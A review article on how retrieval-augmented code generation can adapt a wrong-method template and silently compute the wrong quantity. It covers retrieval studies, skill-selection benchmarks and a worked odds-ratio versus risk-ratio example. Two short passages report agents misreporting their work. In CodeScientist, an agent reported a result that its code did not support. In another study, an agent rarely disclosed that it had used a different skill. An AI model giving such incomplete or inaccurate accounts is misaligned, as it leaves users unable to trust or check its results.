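# Wrong-method templates in retrieval-augmented code generation: how an adapted script can run and measure the wrong quantity

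## How retrieved examples are used to write code, and what it means to measure the wrong quantity

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a language model receives documents or example code fetched from a collection before it writes code. This gives it information beyond its training, such as a company's own functions, the current version of a library, or a statistical routine that somebody has already written and checked. Programmers use the technique to complete code inside large projects, and data-analysis systems use it to turn a question about a table into a script that answers it.

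A *template* is a stored script, function or skill that the model retrieves and has to adapt to a new request. A *wrong-method template* may be good code, and it resembles what the user needs in topic, inputs and outputs, but it computes a different quantity, such as an odds ratio when the user wanted a risk ratio. The adapted script reads the right data, runs to the end and prints a number of the expected kind. A wrong result with no sign of failure is called a *silent error*.

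### From the request to the reported number

Tao, Qin and Liu (2025), in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, divide a retrieval-augmented system into a retriever, which selects material, and a generator, the language model that reads this material together with the request. In an analysis tool, the process runs roughly as follows. The user writes a request in ordinary language. The retriever ranks the entries of a library against the request, and the system copies the top few into the prompt. The model writes a script and the system runs it, often sending any error message back to the model for another attempt. Finally, the system reports the number the script printed, sometimes with a paragraph of interpretation.

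*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) expresses the middle of this process as a formula in which a retrieval function selects pieces from a body of code K, and the generator produces the final code from the prompt P joined with those pieces. The formula has no term for the quantity the user wants. Only the wording of P specifies that quantity, while the retrieved pieces are already written to measure a quantity of their own. If the two differ, the generator has to make any correction.

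### How the search step ranks candidates

Lexical search scores documents by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection and adjusts for document length. *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (2026) classes BM25 as sparse retrieval because it represents each text as a very long vector with a place for every term. Lexical search handles synonyms poorly. A request for a "risk ratio" shares only the word "risk" with a function documented as "relative risk", although the two terms mean the same thing.

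Dense retrieval avoids this problem by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The system embeds the request and every library entry, then returns the entries nearest to the request.

Reranking reorders a shortlist of search results using a slower but finer method. A model called a cross-encoder reads the request and one candidate together and scores the pair, instead of comparing two vectors computed separately. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about digital models of buildings. Its retrieval system runs BM25 and two embedding searches in parallel, merges the three rankings with a fusion rule, reorders the best candidates with a cross-encoder, and puts the top pieces into the agent's context.

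How well a search ranks the right file can depend a good deal on how the query is worded. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took one change to pandas, a Python library for data tables, and used two descriptions of it to search for the file that the developers had edited. When the query described the faulty behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the file first and the embedding search ranked it seventh. When the query was the developer's original title, BM25 ranked the file eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" in the title pulled it toward documentation files, and the embedding search ranked it first. Over the whole benchmark, a fixed combination of the two rankings found edited files better than either one alone, but nothing Xue and colleagues tried could predict which search would do better on a given query. These findings concern only the search step.

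The problem is harder in a library of statistical methods, where two entries can match in nearly every word but differ in one denominator. The next section covers why the wrong entry often ranks first.

### Why analysis agents keep a library of templates

Many current agents store their templates as skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable module outside the model that specifies a workflow, tools and constraints, usually in its own directory. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent at first sees only short descriptions of the skills and opens the full instructions after selecting one. This keeps the prompt small, but the agent chooses a skill before seeing its formula.

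*AGENTADA* (Abaskohi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis agent built around such a library. AgentAda has 74 skills, most taken from notebooks on Kaggle, a website where analysts share data and code. Each skill comes with a Python implementation and a short summary. For each question about a dataset, a language model works out what type of analysis the question needs. The system then embeds the question, compares it with the summaries, retrieves the three closest skills and passes the selected one to the code generator. It prompts the model to apply the method in the exemplar, draw a plot and print a dictionary of key numbers called "stats". If the script crashes, the system adds the error message to the next prompt, for up to three attempts.

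The library seems to help. Annotators with a background in data analytics compared AgentAda with and without its skills on 100 datasets. For depth of analysis, they preferred the version with skills in 48.78% of cases and the version without them in 27.67%. In one example, the agent without skills concluded from a small difference in average length that longer customer reviews tend to be positive. With the skill for Spearman correlation, a measure based on ranks, the agent got a coefficient of −0.0061, which is practically zero. In this example, the template supplied a better method than the model had found alone. The annotators' ratings are weaker evidence on correctness, because none of the six criteria directly covers whether a reported statistic is right.

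A separate test covered the search step. The three retrieved skills included a correct one for 90% of the benchmark questions, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.83. This measure gives a question 1 point if the first correct skill is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, then averages the points. If both figures describe the same lists of three, the correct skill came first for roughly three quarters to four fifths of the questions. That is respectable, but a neighbouring skill came first for the remaining fifth to quarter, and some neighbours are very close. Under correlation analysis, for example, the library holds Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. Each takes two columns and returns a number between −1 and 1, so using the wrong one would not change the format of the printed dictionary.

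AgentAda also has a verification prompt, in which a model reads the finished code and names the skill it demonstrates. This is a sensible check on whether the generator followed its template, but it cannot detect a wrong template. If the search selected the wrong skill, a script that applies that skill will still match the selection.

CodeScientist relies on stored code even more openly. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built it to design and run computer experiments on AI agents, and gave it a library of ten vetted snippets for common jobs such as calling a language model, drawing a plot or comparing two systems by bootstrap resampling. A planning model reads summaries of the snippets and lists the ones the experiment needs, so there is no similarity search. In the prompts, the researchers call the experiment builder "template-based", explain that this reduces errors in implementation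 and research method, and instruct the model to "DIRECTLY COPY" the snippets as far as it can. The caution is understandable, since the average experiment had 506 lines of generated code and only 41% of the experiments finished successfully.

In one finished experiment, CodeScientist reported that an agent that built and verified a graph of its surroundings outperformed a simpler agent. Two of three external reviewers, who read the paper without the code, considered the result sound. A reviewer who did read the code found that the agent never used its graph and picked its actions at random. The account does not trace this silent error to a badly chosen snippet, so it is not a case of a wrong-method template, but an error from such a template would take just as much work to detect. Jansen and colleagues note that the offending code may be one or a few lines in a long program.

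The strongest models may no longer need templates for textbook statistics such as the risk ratio. Tao and colleagues note that strong models often gain little from retrieval when the task involves libraries they have already memorised. But templates can also supply information that a model cannot have learned beforehand. The CodeScientist snippets, for example, document the peculiarities of the environment in which the code has to run.

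### Three questions about a result

The *target quantity* is the quantity that the request specifies, including its population, unit and formula; statisticians call it the estimand. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, gives an example of a wrong unit. In fertility studies, a woman may go through several cycles of treatment, and an analyst who uses cycles instead of women as the denominator has made an error even if every formula is correct. The chapter also distinguishes the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect of their adhering to it. Estimating these two effects can require different data from the same trial.

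Code has *method identity* when it computes the target quantity by the requested method, regardless of its names and labels. A function called "risk_ratio" that divides one odds by another lacks it. Code can also lack method identity when it computes the right quantity. For example, log-binomial regression and Poisson regression with robust standard errors both estimate risk ratios directly (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011, *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*). If the user specified one and the script uses the other, the script estimates the right quantity by the wrong method. That would usually be a much smaller problem than reporting an odds ratio.

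An *output schema* is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types, units and shape that a result must have. Software can also run this kind of check between the steps of a calculation. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry system in which each step declares the type of input it accepts, and the software validates the input before running the step. The type for a molecule includes checks on physical plausibility, such as its electric charge. Yet in one exercise GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, frequently generated cycloalkenes when the task called for cycloalkanes. Both are valid kinds of molecule. No retrieved template was involved in that mistake, but it shows that an object can satisfy a description of its form and still be the wrong object.

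With these terms it is possible to keep apart three questions that people easily run together:

- Does the script run? An *execution check*, which accepts a program because it reaches the end without an error, settles this and nothing more.
- Does the result have the right form? A comparison with the output schema settles this.
- Is it the right quantity? This depends on the computation itself, so somebody or something has to examine the formula, or try the script on data for which the correct answer is known.

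### A risk ratio and an odds ratio from the same data

Later sections return to the following constructed example. An event occurs in 40 of 100 treated people and 20 of 100 controls. The user asks for the risk ratio.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines risk as the number of people with the event divided by the total number in the group. Odds are the number with the event divided by the number without it. The treated group therefore has a risk of 40/100 and odds of 40/60. Suppose the retriever returns a template for the odds ratio. The template takes the same four counts and also outputs a ratio with a 95% confidence interval.

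| | Risk ratio (requested) | Odds ratio (template) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (40/100) / (20/100) | (40/60) / (20/80) |
| Result | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 95% interval | 1.26 to 3.17 | 1.42 to 5.02 |
| Script runs | yes | yes |
| Positive number, interval above 1 | yes | yes |
| Target quantity | yes | no |

The two scripts also compute their intervals in nearly the same way. As is usual for ratios, both take the logarithm of the result, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. For the risk ratio the standard error is √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100), or about 0.235. For the odds ratio it is √(1/40 + 1/60 + 1/20 + 1/80), or about 0.323. Someone skimming the scripts would have to look at the denominators to tell them apart.

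An odds ratio of 2.67 describes these data correctly, but a reader who mistakes it for a risk ratio will conclude that treated people are 2.67 times as likely to have the event. With a control risk of 20%, that would mean about 53 events among the 100 treated people, when there were 40. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − control risk)/(1 − treated risk), which here is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33. This factor is close to 1 when events are rare. With 4 events among the treated and 2 among the controls, the risk ratio is still 2.00 and the odds ratio is 2.04, so a developer who tried out the template on such data would probably not notice the error. Knol and colleagues consider the odds ratio a safe approximation of the risk ratio up to an incidence of roughly 10%.

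Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio also exaggerates reductions, because an odds ratio below 1 is smaller than the corresponding risk ratio. Knol and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a study of referrals for a heart examination gave an odds ratio of 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients, and for women compared with men. A newspaper reported that Black people and women were 40% less likely to be referred. The risk ratio was 0.93, which means they were 7% less likely.

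In that case the researchers had at least called their number an odds ratio. A script adapted from a wrong-method template may print an odds ratio under the name in the user's request, "risk ratio", so even a reader who knows the difference has no warning. The reader also cannot correct the figure without the underlying counts. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial of subsidies for malaria tests in which an odds ratio of 2.7 corresponded to a risk ratio of 1.45. In the constructed example, almost the same odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.00. The risk ratios differ because the outcome was not equally common in the two studies' comparison groups, and a ratio reported with only its interval omits that information.

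## Why search ranks an example of the wrong method first

A search step scores a library entry by adding up everything it has in common with the request. Analysis scripts usually share many steps unrelated to the statistic, such as loading a file, selecting columns by name, drawing a plot and writing the result, and these steps all add words to the code and its description. The method may take up only one word of the description and one line of the code. A script that uses the wrong method can therefore outscore one that uses the right method if the rest of it matches the request more closely.

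### One word against five

Suppose the request for a risk ratio is reduced to nine keywords: ratio, treated, control, events, table, confidence, interval, json, risk. Suppose also that the library holds an odds-ratio script written for clinical trials and a correct risk-ratio script written for cohort studies, in which researchers follow people with and without a particular exposure.

| | Odds-ratio script | Risk-ratio script |
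|---|---|---|
| Description | odds, ratio, treated, control, events, table, confidence, interval, json | risk, ratio, exposed, unexposed, cases, cohort, confidence, interval, csv |
| Words shared with the request | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct words in request and description together | 10 | 14 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The wrong script ranks first by a wide margin. An epidemiologist would see that "exposed" can stand in for "treated" here and that "odds" rules out the first script, but in the word count, "odds" only adds one to the denominator.

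BM25 gives rare words more weight, so the right script could rank first if "risk" were rare enough. Three of the request's words (ratio, confidence and interval) occur in both descriptions and add equally to both scores. The right script also matches "risk", while the wrong one also matches treated, control, events, table and json. In a library of 200 scripts where each of those five words occurs in half the entries, BM25's usual rarity formula gives each a weight of 0.69, or 3.47 together. "Risk" outweighs them only if it occurs in at most five of the 200 scripts. In a library of medical statistics, full of risk differences, relative risks and risk scores, it would occur in far more. The word "odds" doesn't lower the wrong script's score, because BM25 counts only words in the query and both descriptions have the same length.

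### What embeddings improve and what they leave alone

An embedding search would do better on this example because it places "exposed" near "treated" and "cases" near "events", which brings the right script closer to the request. But the wrong script stays close too, because the search also places "odds ratio" near "risk ratio", terms that appear in the same textbooks and often in the same sentence.

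Embedding models for code also depend on wording. In *SACL*, Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025) removed the wording from Python functions in stages without changing what the functions compute. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the embedding model GIST-large ranked the right function first for 98.6% of the queries with the original code. That figure fell to 62.4% without docstrings and comments, to 22.0% after the researchers also replaced function names with placeholders such as "func_0", and to 9.0% after they replaced variable names too. Language models that picked the best match from a list of candidates also did much worse on the stripped code.

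A second test by Gupta and colleagues is closer to the problem of a wrong-method template. On HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, they compared removing names and documentation from every function with removing them from only the right one. The right function's average rank was 87 when its competitors were also stripped and 288 when they were not. So a well-documented script for the wrong job can rank above a poorly documented script for the right one. The two embedding models in these tests are old, and programming exercises differ from each other much more than an odds ratio differs from a risk ratio. The next section covers one possible remedy, retrievers trained on properties of the data instead of wording.

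Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSight*, trace part of the trouble to boilerplate. Their example is a pair of skills called Image Resize and Image Crop, whose documents have much the same text about inputs, conditions and usage. A dense retriever scores a query **q** against a document **d** by their inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Xiao and colleagues split this score in two:

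**q**·**d** = (P**q**)·(P**d**) + ((I − P)**q**)·((I − P)**d**)

Here the matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part along a few "background" directions. To find these directions, the method takes each word that occurs in many skill documents, averages the embeddings of the documents containing it, and extracts the main directions of those averages. The first term then measures agreement on boilerplate, and the second measures agreement on everything else. Skill documents had more of their embedding in the background part than queries did, while in ordinary text collections documents and queries were about equal.

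SkillSight drops the first term and adds a bonus for matching uncommon words. On SRA-Bench, a collection of about 26,000 skills, these changes raised the share of needed skills found in the top ten from 66% to 86%. Boilerplate was evidently hurting the ranking, although the bonus accounts for some of the gain. The correction is limited for closely related methods because it removes only what most of the library has in common. An odds-ratio script and a risk-ratio script also share a two-by-two table, a logarithm, and a confidence interval for a ratio. Little of this is common across a whole library, so most of it stays in the second term.

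Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, tested how well search ranks correct functions above copies that differ by a single edit. They collected 939 Python tasks, each with one correct function and up to four copies containing one deliberate error, such as a wrong operator or swapped arguments, and ran all the functions against tests. The best of 23 embedding configurations, which used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, placed a correct function in the top ten for every query but first for only 33.1%. A random pick among five near-identical functions would be correct 20% of the time. The same configuration placed a correct function first for 99.3% of queries when the faulty copies were removed from the library, and for 67.8% when the library held one faulty copy per task. BM25 placed a correct function first for 5.8% of queries.

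These embeddings clearly captured the topic but very little of the computation. Changing a denominator is an edit about the same size as those Kapoor and Khan made. Their test is harder than searching the usual library in one way, because all the copies of a function had the same name, whereas an odds-ratio template will usually have "odds" in its title. The faulty copies also contained bugs rather than legitimate methods for another purpose. The figures measure only the search step, in a library known to contain a near-copy.

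### Two good skills with the same purpose

Ding, Liu and colleagues studied the legitimate kind of competitor in *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026). Their benchmark, SameCapRisk-Bench, has 890 units. Each pairs a skill that fits a request with a sibling that serves the same broad purpose but violates one of the request's requirements. In their opening example, the user wants a map and a dictionary of distances. The sibling computes both but returns only the map, so it would be the right choice for somebody who wanted just the map.

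The researchers sort the conflicts into twelve types by the smallest correction that would make the sibling fit. A wrong-method template belongs under "computation rule", which has 126 units. Another 124 units concern field or parameter binding, where the sibling reads the wrong input. A script that reads the number of treatment cycles when the request needs the number of women would be an example. In 57 units the sibling returns its result in the wrong schema, and in another 57 it relies on a precondition that is not met. Nearly half of the benchmark concerns what kind of evidence a document provides, such as whether it sets out the rules for a decision or records one already made.

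Three metrics describe the top three results. Recall@3 is the share of queries for which these results include the fitting skill. The harmful sibling rate, HSR@3, is the share for which they include the conflicting sibling. CleanHit@3 is the share for which they include the fitting skill but not the sibling. If the fitting skill ranks first and the sibling second, the query counts toward Recall@3 but not CleanHit@3.

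Ding and colleagues tested four retrievers built for skills (SkillRet, SkillSight, SkillRouter and R3-Skill) along with several general methods. On the 1,235 queries kept for the main evaluation, the four had a pooled Recall@3 of 0.903 to 0.944. Retrieval looks further from solved when the queries are separated by type than when they are pooled.

| Type of query | Queries | Recall@3 | HSR@3 | CleanHit@3 |
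|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-task: a requirement from an existing benchmark task | 411 | 0.766–0.893 | 0.737–0.881 | 0.029–0.075 |
| Source-role: a request for a certain kind of evidence | 774 | 0.953–0.988 | 0.099–0.120 | 0.833–0.885 |
| Output-interface: a request for an exact return value or side effect | 50 | 0.880–0.940 | 0.860–0.940 | 0.000–0.020 |

The source-task queries are the ones that resemble requests to an analysis tool. Many come from collections of mathematical problems and medical calculations. The conflicting skill ranked in the top three for 74 to 88% of these queries and first for 25 to 29%. The source-role queries are much easier, perhaps because their wording makes the distinction clear. For example, one pair consists of a "Policy Rubric Procedure" and a "Case Record Procedure". Source-role queries make up 63% of the evaluation and account for most of the good pooled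 result. Ding and colleagues warn that the query types also differ in length, origin and candidate pool, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the conflict.

The 118 computation-rule queries in the main evaluation come closest to measuring wrong-method retrieval directly. The four specialised retrievers found the fitting skill in the top three for 70 to 87% of these queries, but found it without its sibling for only 3 to 6%. SkillSight and R3-Skill tied for the best score on this second measure, CleanHit, at 0.059. Removing boilerplate helps a retriever find the right family of skills, but evidently does little to help it distinguish between skills in that family.

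Even when a retriever finds both the fitting skill and the sibling, it orders them poorly. For 309 source-task queries, all seven neural methods in the study had both skills in their top twenty. The fitting skill ranked higher in 52 to 70% of these cases, depending on the method, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These rates apply to a library in which the researchers gave every request a close competitor. To make a source-task sibling, they altered the relevant part of a skill and kept the rest comparable. The rates don't measure how often ordinary libraries contain such pairs. The labels seem sound, though nobody has yet measured agreement among independent human annotators. Two language models, shown the skills without the labels, agreed with the recorded answer throughout on 88 of 96 sampled units. The review that followed found five faulty units, which the researchers corrected.

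When a sibling appears in the top three, an agent that reads all three candidates may still choose correctly. Ding and colleagues ran no agents and executed no retrieved skills on the requests, so they did not observe whether bad rankings caused wrong results. The 25 to 29% figure applies to a tool that automatically adapts the top result. For a tool like AgentAda, which retrieves three skills and passes one on, much depends on which of the three it chooses.

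### When the deciding passage never reaches the ranker

A reranker processes the request and a candidate together, so it is more likely to detect a conflicting requirement. In the same study, BGE, a standard reranker, raised CleanHit@3 by 0.085 over all queries, but almost all of the gain came from the easy source-role queries. On source-task queries the gain was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.028. Rerankers are not dependable on code in general either. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested four public rerankers on three kinds of code search, and none was a net improvement on all three.

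Part of the reason is that the BGE reranker had an input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the query and the skill together, and skill documents are often much longer. For 302 of the 411 source-task queries, truncating the input removed every passage in which the two skills differed, so the reranker received the same text for both and could not distinguish them.

Ding and colleagues then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and kept the same twenty candidates. The number of source-task queries with identical inputs fell from 302 to 57. The share with the conflicting sibling in first place fell from 31.9% to 23.6%, a worthwhile improvement for a tool that uses only the top result. CleanHit@3 rose from 0.056 to 0.063, which is within the margin of error. The sibling mostly dropped a place or two and stayed in the top three. The longer input contained more than the deciding passage,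 so the experiment cannot show that this passage made the difference. Giving the embedding search a longer input brought 27 more fitting skills into the top three but also 31 more siblings, so it had no overall benefit.

An agent that sees only names and short descriptions has even less information than a reranker limited to 512 tokens. *SkillRouter* (2026) reports that, in a library of about 80,000 skills, hiding the body of the skill documents lowered the performance of typical retrievers and rerankers by 37 to 44 percentage points. Much of the information that identifies the right skill appears to be in the body, which many agents open only after choosing a skill.

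Descriptions could carry that information, but they often do not. According to *Skill++* (2026), a description written from the body of one skill alone tends to list capabilities that many similar skills share. The obvious summary of an odds-ratio script, "compares event rates in two groups and reports a ratio with a confidence interval", also fits a risk-ratio script. *Skill++* also notes that some descriptions claim capabilities the body does not support, so they match requests that other skills should handle. Anyone who can add examples to a library could exploit this weakness.

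### When a language model chooses from the list

In many agents a language model makes the final choice, and it can reason about the difference between a sum and an average. Li (2026) tested this with such pairs in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. One skill, "calculate_sum", is described as "Add all numbers together", and its competitor, "compute_average", as "Compute the mean of all values". For 3, 7 and 2, the first returns 12 and the second returns 4. Both take a list and return a number, so a wrong choice would look normal in the output.

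With up to 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time. Accuracy fell by 7 to 30% when Li added one competitor for every skill, and by 17 to 63% with two. With ten original skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. The larger library does not explain the drop, because replacing unrelated skills with confusable pairs in libraries of exactly 20 skills also lowered accuracy by 18 to 30%. Each of Li's requests called for one specific operation, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the errors. However, both models are several generations old, and a current model would be unlikely to confuse a sum with an average.

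Newer models still have trouble with realistic skills. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that were hard to complete without certain skills, then added five distractors to each library: two unrelated skills and three that were similar to the right ones but inapplicable. Their selection score falls when an agent misses a skill it needs or opens one it does not need.

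| Model | Only the right skills | With five distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 96 |
| Opus 4.7 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 44 |

The stronger models lost little here but more in larger libraries. In a separate test of selection alone, Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of distractors at 50 and varied how closely they resembled the right skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 among random, unrelated distractors and 0.59 among highly similar ones. Opus 4.7 went from 0.87 to 0.71. The models could search the library and open the documents, so they did not have to rely on short descriptions. The score does not distinguish between replacing the right skill with a wrong one and opening both, and only replacement corresponds directly to adapting a wrong-method template.

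Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *SKILL-USE*. They placed one relevant skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and recorded whether the agent opened that skill, a different one or none. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten and then changed little. At ten skills and above, the agent opened nothing in nearly all the failures. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as "test-driven-development".

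The two findings are compatible, because Han and colleagues drew their distractors at random from a varied collection. An agent that needs a database skill is unlikely to open one for business planning. Their experiment used a library of mostly unrelated skills, while the experiments of Li and of Zhu and colleagues included skills similar to the right one. Another test by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They wrote 53 tasks that overlapped with a skill in topic but did not need its procedure. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which were among the best at opening relevant skills, were also the most likely to open one unnecessarily, mainly when asked for a document on the skill's subject.

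Opening the wrong skill is less common than opening none, but it may matter more for silent errors. An agent that opens no skill writes the code from its own knowledge and will probably get a textbook statistic such as the risk ratio right. An agent that opens the odds-ratio skill instead starts from a working formula for a different quantity, so its code can run without error and compute the wrong one.

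### How common close neighbours are

A carefully maintained library may have few entries with closely similar descriptions. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, compared the descriptions in their library of 163 research skills, using a word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight. For half of the skills, the most similar other skill scored 0.15 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.40, for two toolkits for computational chemistry, and the next most similar pairs also did related work, including two skills for study design. Thirty-three descriptions include the name of another skill, with guidance on when the agent should use that one instead.

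Kassis and colleagues note that this measures wording, not what any agent would choose. Comparing descriptions can also miss competitors. In the constructed example, the odds-ratio and risk-ratio descriptions share only three of fifteen words, so such a check would give the pair a low priority. They still compete, because the same request matches both.

Libraries that nobody planned as a whole are worse. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills sits alongside another that does the same job. Teams, individual developers and plugins all contribute skills, and some projects copy whole collections. Many of the overlapping pairs concern conventions such as commit message format, and they do not count how many pairs involve statistical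 methods.

The researchers also ran the agent on 312 such pairs, with three models. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill, although the tasks still counted as completed. The order in which the skills were listed made almost no difference. When the agent used the similar skill instead of the original, its final reply named the skill in only 0.9% of runs. Users are therefore unlikely to learn that the agent worked from a different example unless they inspect the record of what it opened.

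## Searching by method and data type, and declining to use an example

Some remedies apply before the model writes any code. A library's owner can improve the search by recording more about each method or by rewriting descriptions so that a model can distinguish similar methods. The system can also decline to use an example when none fits. Without that option, a search that always returns its top three results will supply an odds-ratio template for a risk-ratio request whenever the library has nothing closer.

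### Recording the data that each function requires

*DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for R, a programming language popular among statisticians. Two R functions may serve the same purpose but suit different data. For instance, a clustering method for sparse gene data with thousands of columns may be a poor choice for a small table of measurements.

The researchers took the documentation of 1,000 R packages, dropped general utilities such as file handling, and kept 8,191 functions. A language model then wrote a profile of the data each function requires: the kind of data (a table, a time series, a graph), the type of variable, the assumed distribution, the number of dimensions, the treatment of missing values and any special constraints.

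A single encoder computes embeddings for both the requests and the functions. For a function, its input is the documentation joined with the profile. The score of a request-function pair is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

To train the encoder, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 30 requests for each function. Training uses batches of N matching pairs. For request i and function j, let zᵢⱼ be their cosine similarity divided by a "temperature", a learned number that sets how strongly small differences count. Training minimises this loss:

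L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [log Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ) − zᵢᵢ] + (1/2N) Σᵢ [log Σⱼ exp(zⱼᵢ) − zᵢᵢ]

In the left-hand sum, zᵢᵢ is the score of the right function for request i, and the logarithm combines the scores of all N functions in the batch. The logarithm minus zᵢᵢ is close to zero if the right function scores far above the rest, and it grows as a wrong function's score approaches the right one's. With two functions, scores of 5 for the right one and 3 for the wrong one give log(e⁵ + e³) − 5, or 0.13. If the wrong one scores 4.9, the result is 0.64. The right-hand sum makes the same comparison in reverse, holding the function fixed and comparing requests, which is why the loss is called symmetric. Dividing by 2N averages over the requests and the two directions.

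The wrong functions in this comparison are the others in the batch. Sun and colleagues used batches of 256, so if they filled them at random, a function shared a batch with any particular neighbour only about 3% of the time. Most of the training signal must therefore come from easier contrasts. A developer who mainly wanted to separate odds ratios from risk ratios would deliberately put functions for both in the same batch.

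An agent called RCodingAgent uses the search tool. It inspects the user's dataset, adds what it finds to the request, retrieves the top three functions and reads their documentation before writing R code. Its prompt includes an instruction to prefer a specific retrieved function over the model's general knowledge, which is good advice only when the search has found the right function.

### How well the search works

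Sun and colleagues measured the ranking with NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain). When each request has one right function, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1) if that function is at rank r in the top ten, and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The average score over all requests, written as a percentage, rose by between 13.4 and 32.7 percentage points across nine embedding models. The table gives results for MiniLM, the small model that the agent uses.

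| Test | Requests | NDCG@10 | Right function first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32,764 | 61.3 | 44.1% |
| Trained on documentation without profiles | 32,764 | 84.9 | 77.3% |
| Trained with profiles | 32,764 | 93.9 | 88.2% |
| Same purpose, different distributions | 2,584 | 92.1 | 84.9% |
| Similar profiles, different tasks | 29,364 | 93.9 | 88.2% |
| Functions absent from training | 37,025 | 85.1 | 72.7% |
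| Packages absent from training | 35,278 | 85.8 | 75.5% |

The profiles help, but the test requests favour them. The researchers prompted a language model to rely heavily on the profile when writing requests, so most requests describe their data in more detail than a hurried user would. With these descriptions removed from the requests, the version without profiles ranked the right function first 55.1% of the time, down from 77.3%. Shared vocabulary is not the main explanation, since replacing terms such as "Gaussian" with "bell-shaped" lowered the full system's NDCG@10 by only 1.2 points. The researchers also tried 45 requests that a statistician had earlier written to ChatGPT, each of which at least one function in the library could handle. A suitable function ranked first for 38 of them and in the top three for 44.

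The result for functions absent from training matters most to anyone who keeps adding templates. The trained model ranked a different function first for more than a quarter of those requests. That is still better than the best untrained model, which did so for about a third of the standard requests.

The row for similar profiles and different tasks is at most indirect evidence on wrong-method templates, because the task labels are broad, such as "two-sample hypothesis test". An odds-ratio function and a risk-ratio function both need two binary variables in a small table, and could easily have the same task label. For that pair, the profile does not help distinguish them, and the search depends on the documentation. DARE is designed for a different mistake, choosing a method whose assumptions do not fit the data.

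A field for the quantity that a function returns would be a natural addition. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that could use this field as a strict filter. Its search removes every skill whose recorded fields, such as task family or tools, do not match the request, then ranks the rest. Requiring "risk ratio" would exclude the odds-ratio template before ranking, but requiring only "comparison of two groups" would keep both the risk-ratio and odds-ratio templates.

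Any such field has to be accurate. A doctoral student in statistics checked 889 claims in 100 of the DARE profiles against the documentation, which contradicted 56 of them and was not enough to confirm or refute another 25. With an error like that, a strict filter would remove the right function from the results, although a ranking can still include it.

### What the gain in accuracy measures

To test the whole agent, Sun and colleagues built RStatBench, a set of 100 statistical tasks with known numerical answers. Mean accuracy across ten language models rose from 31.8% without retrieval to 62.2% with it. Every model improved, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

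This compares retrieval with no retrieval. No version of the agent used an ordinary search, so the gain does not show how many wrong-method retrievals DARE avoided. The tasks also came from example scripts in the library, which guaranteed that it contained a right function. Part of the gain came from more runs producing an answer. Of 1,000 runs in each condition, incorrect ones fell from 682 to 378, and 138 of the 304 fewer failures were runs that had previously ended without an answer.

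Retrieval corrected some wrong methods. One task asked for "est_a", a regulatory score that measures how strongly a stretch of DNA influences gene activity. Without the documentation, the agent computed a simple log ratio of two counts, labeled it "est_a" and reported −0.348. The reference value was −0.219. The agent made this silent error without using a template, and the right template fixed it. In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the requested test with a generic one and got a p-value of 0.0015 instead of 0.001, which few readers would have questioned.

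With retrieval on, 209 runs still reported a wrong numerical or statistical result. Answers classed as having a wrong method, target or extraction fell from five to three, but the researchers sorted failures by how the final answer looked, so a wrong method would usually count as a wrong number. Better search cannot prevent errors like those in one task, where all ten models received the right documentation but reported figures from a model configuration that the user had not requested.

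### Rewriting descriptions so that neighbours differ

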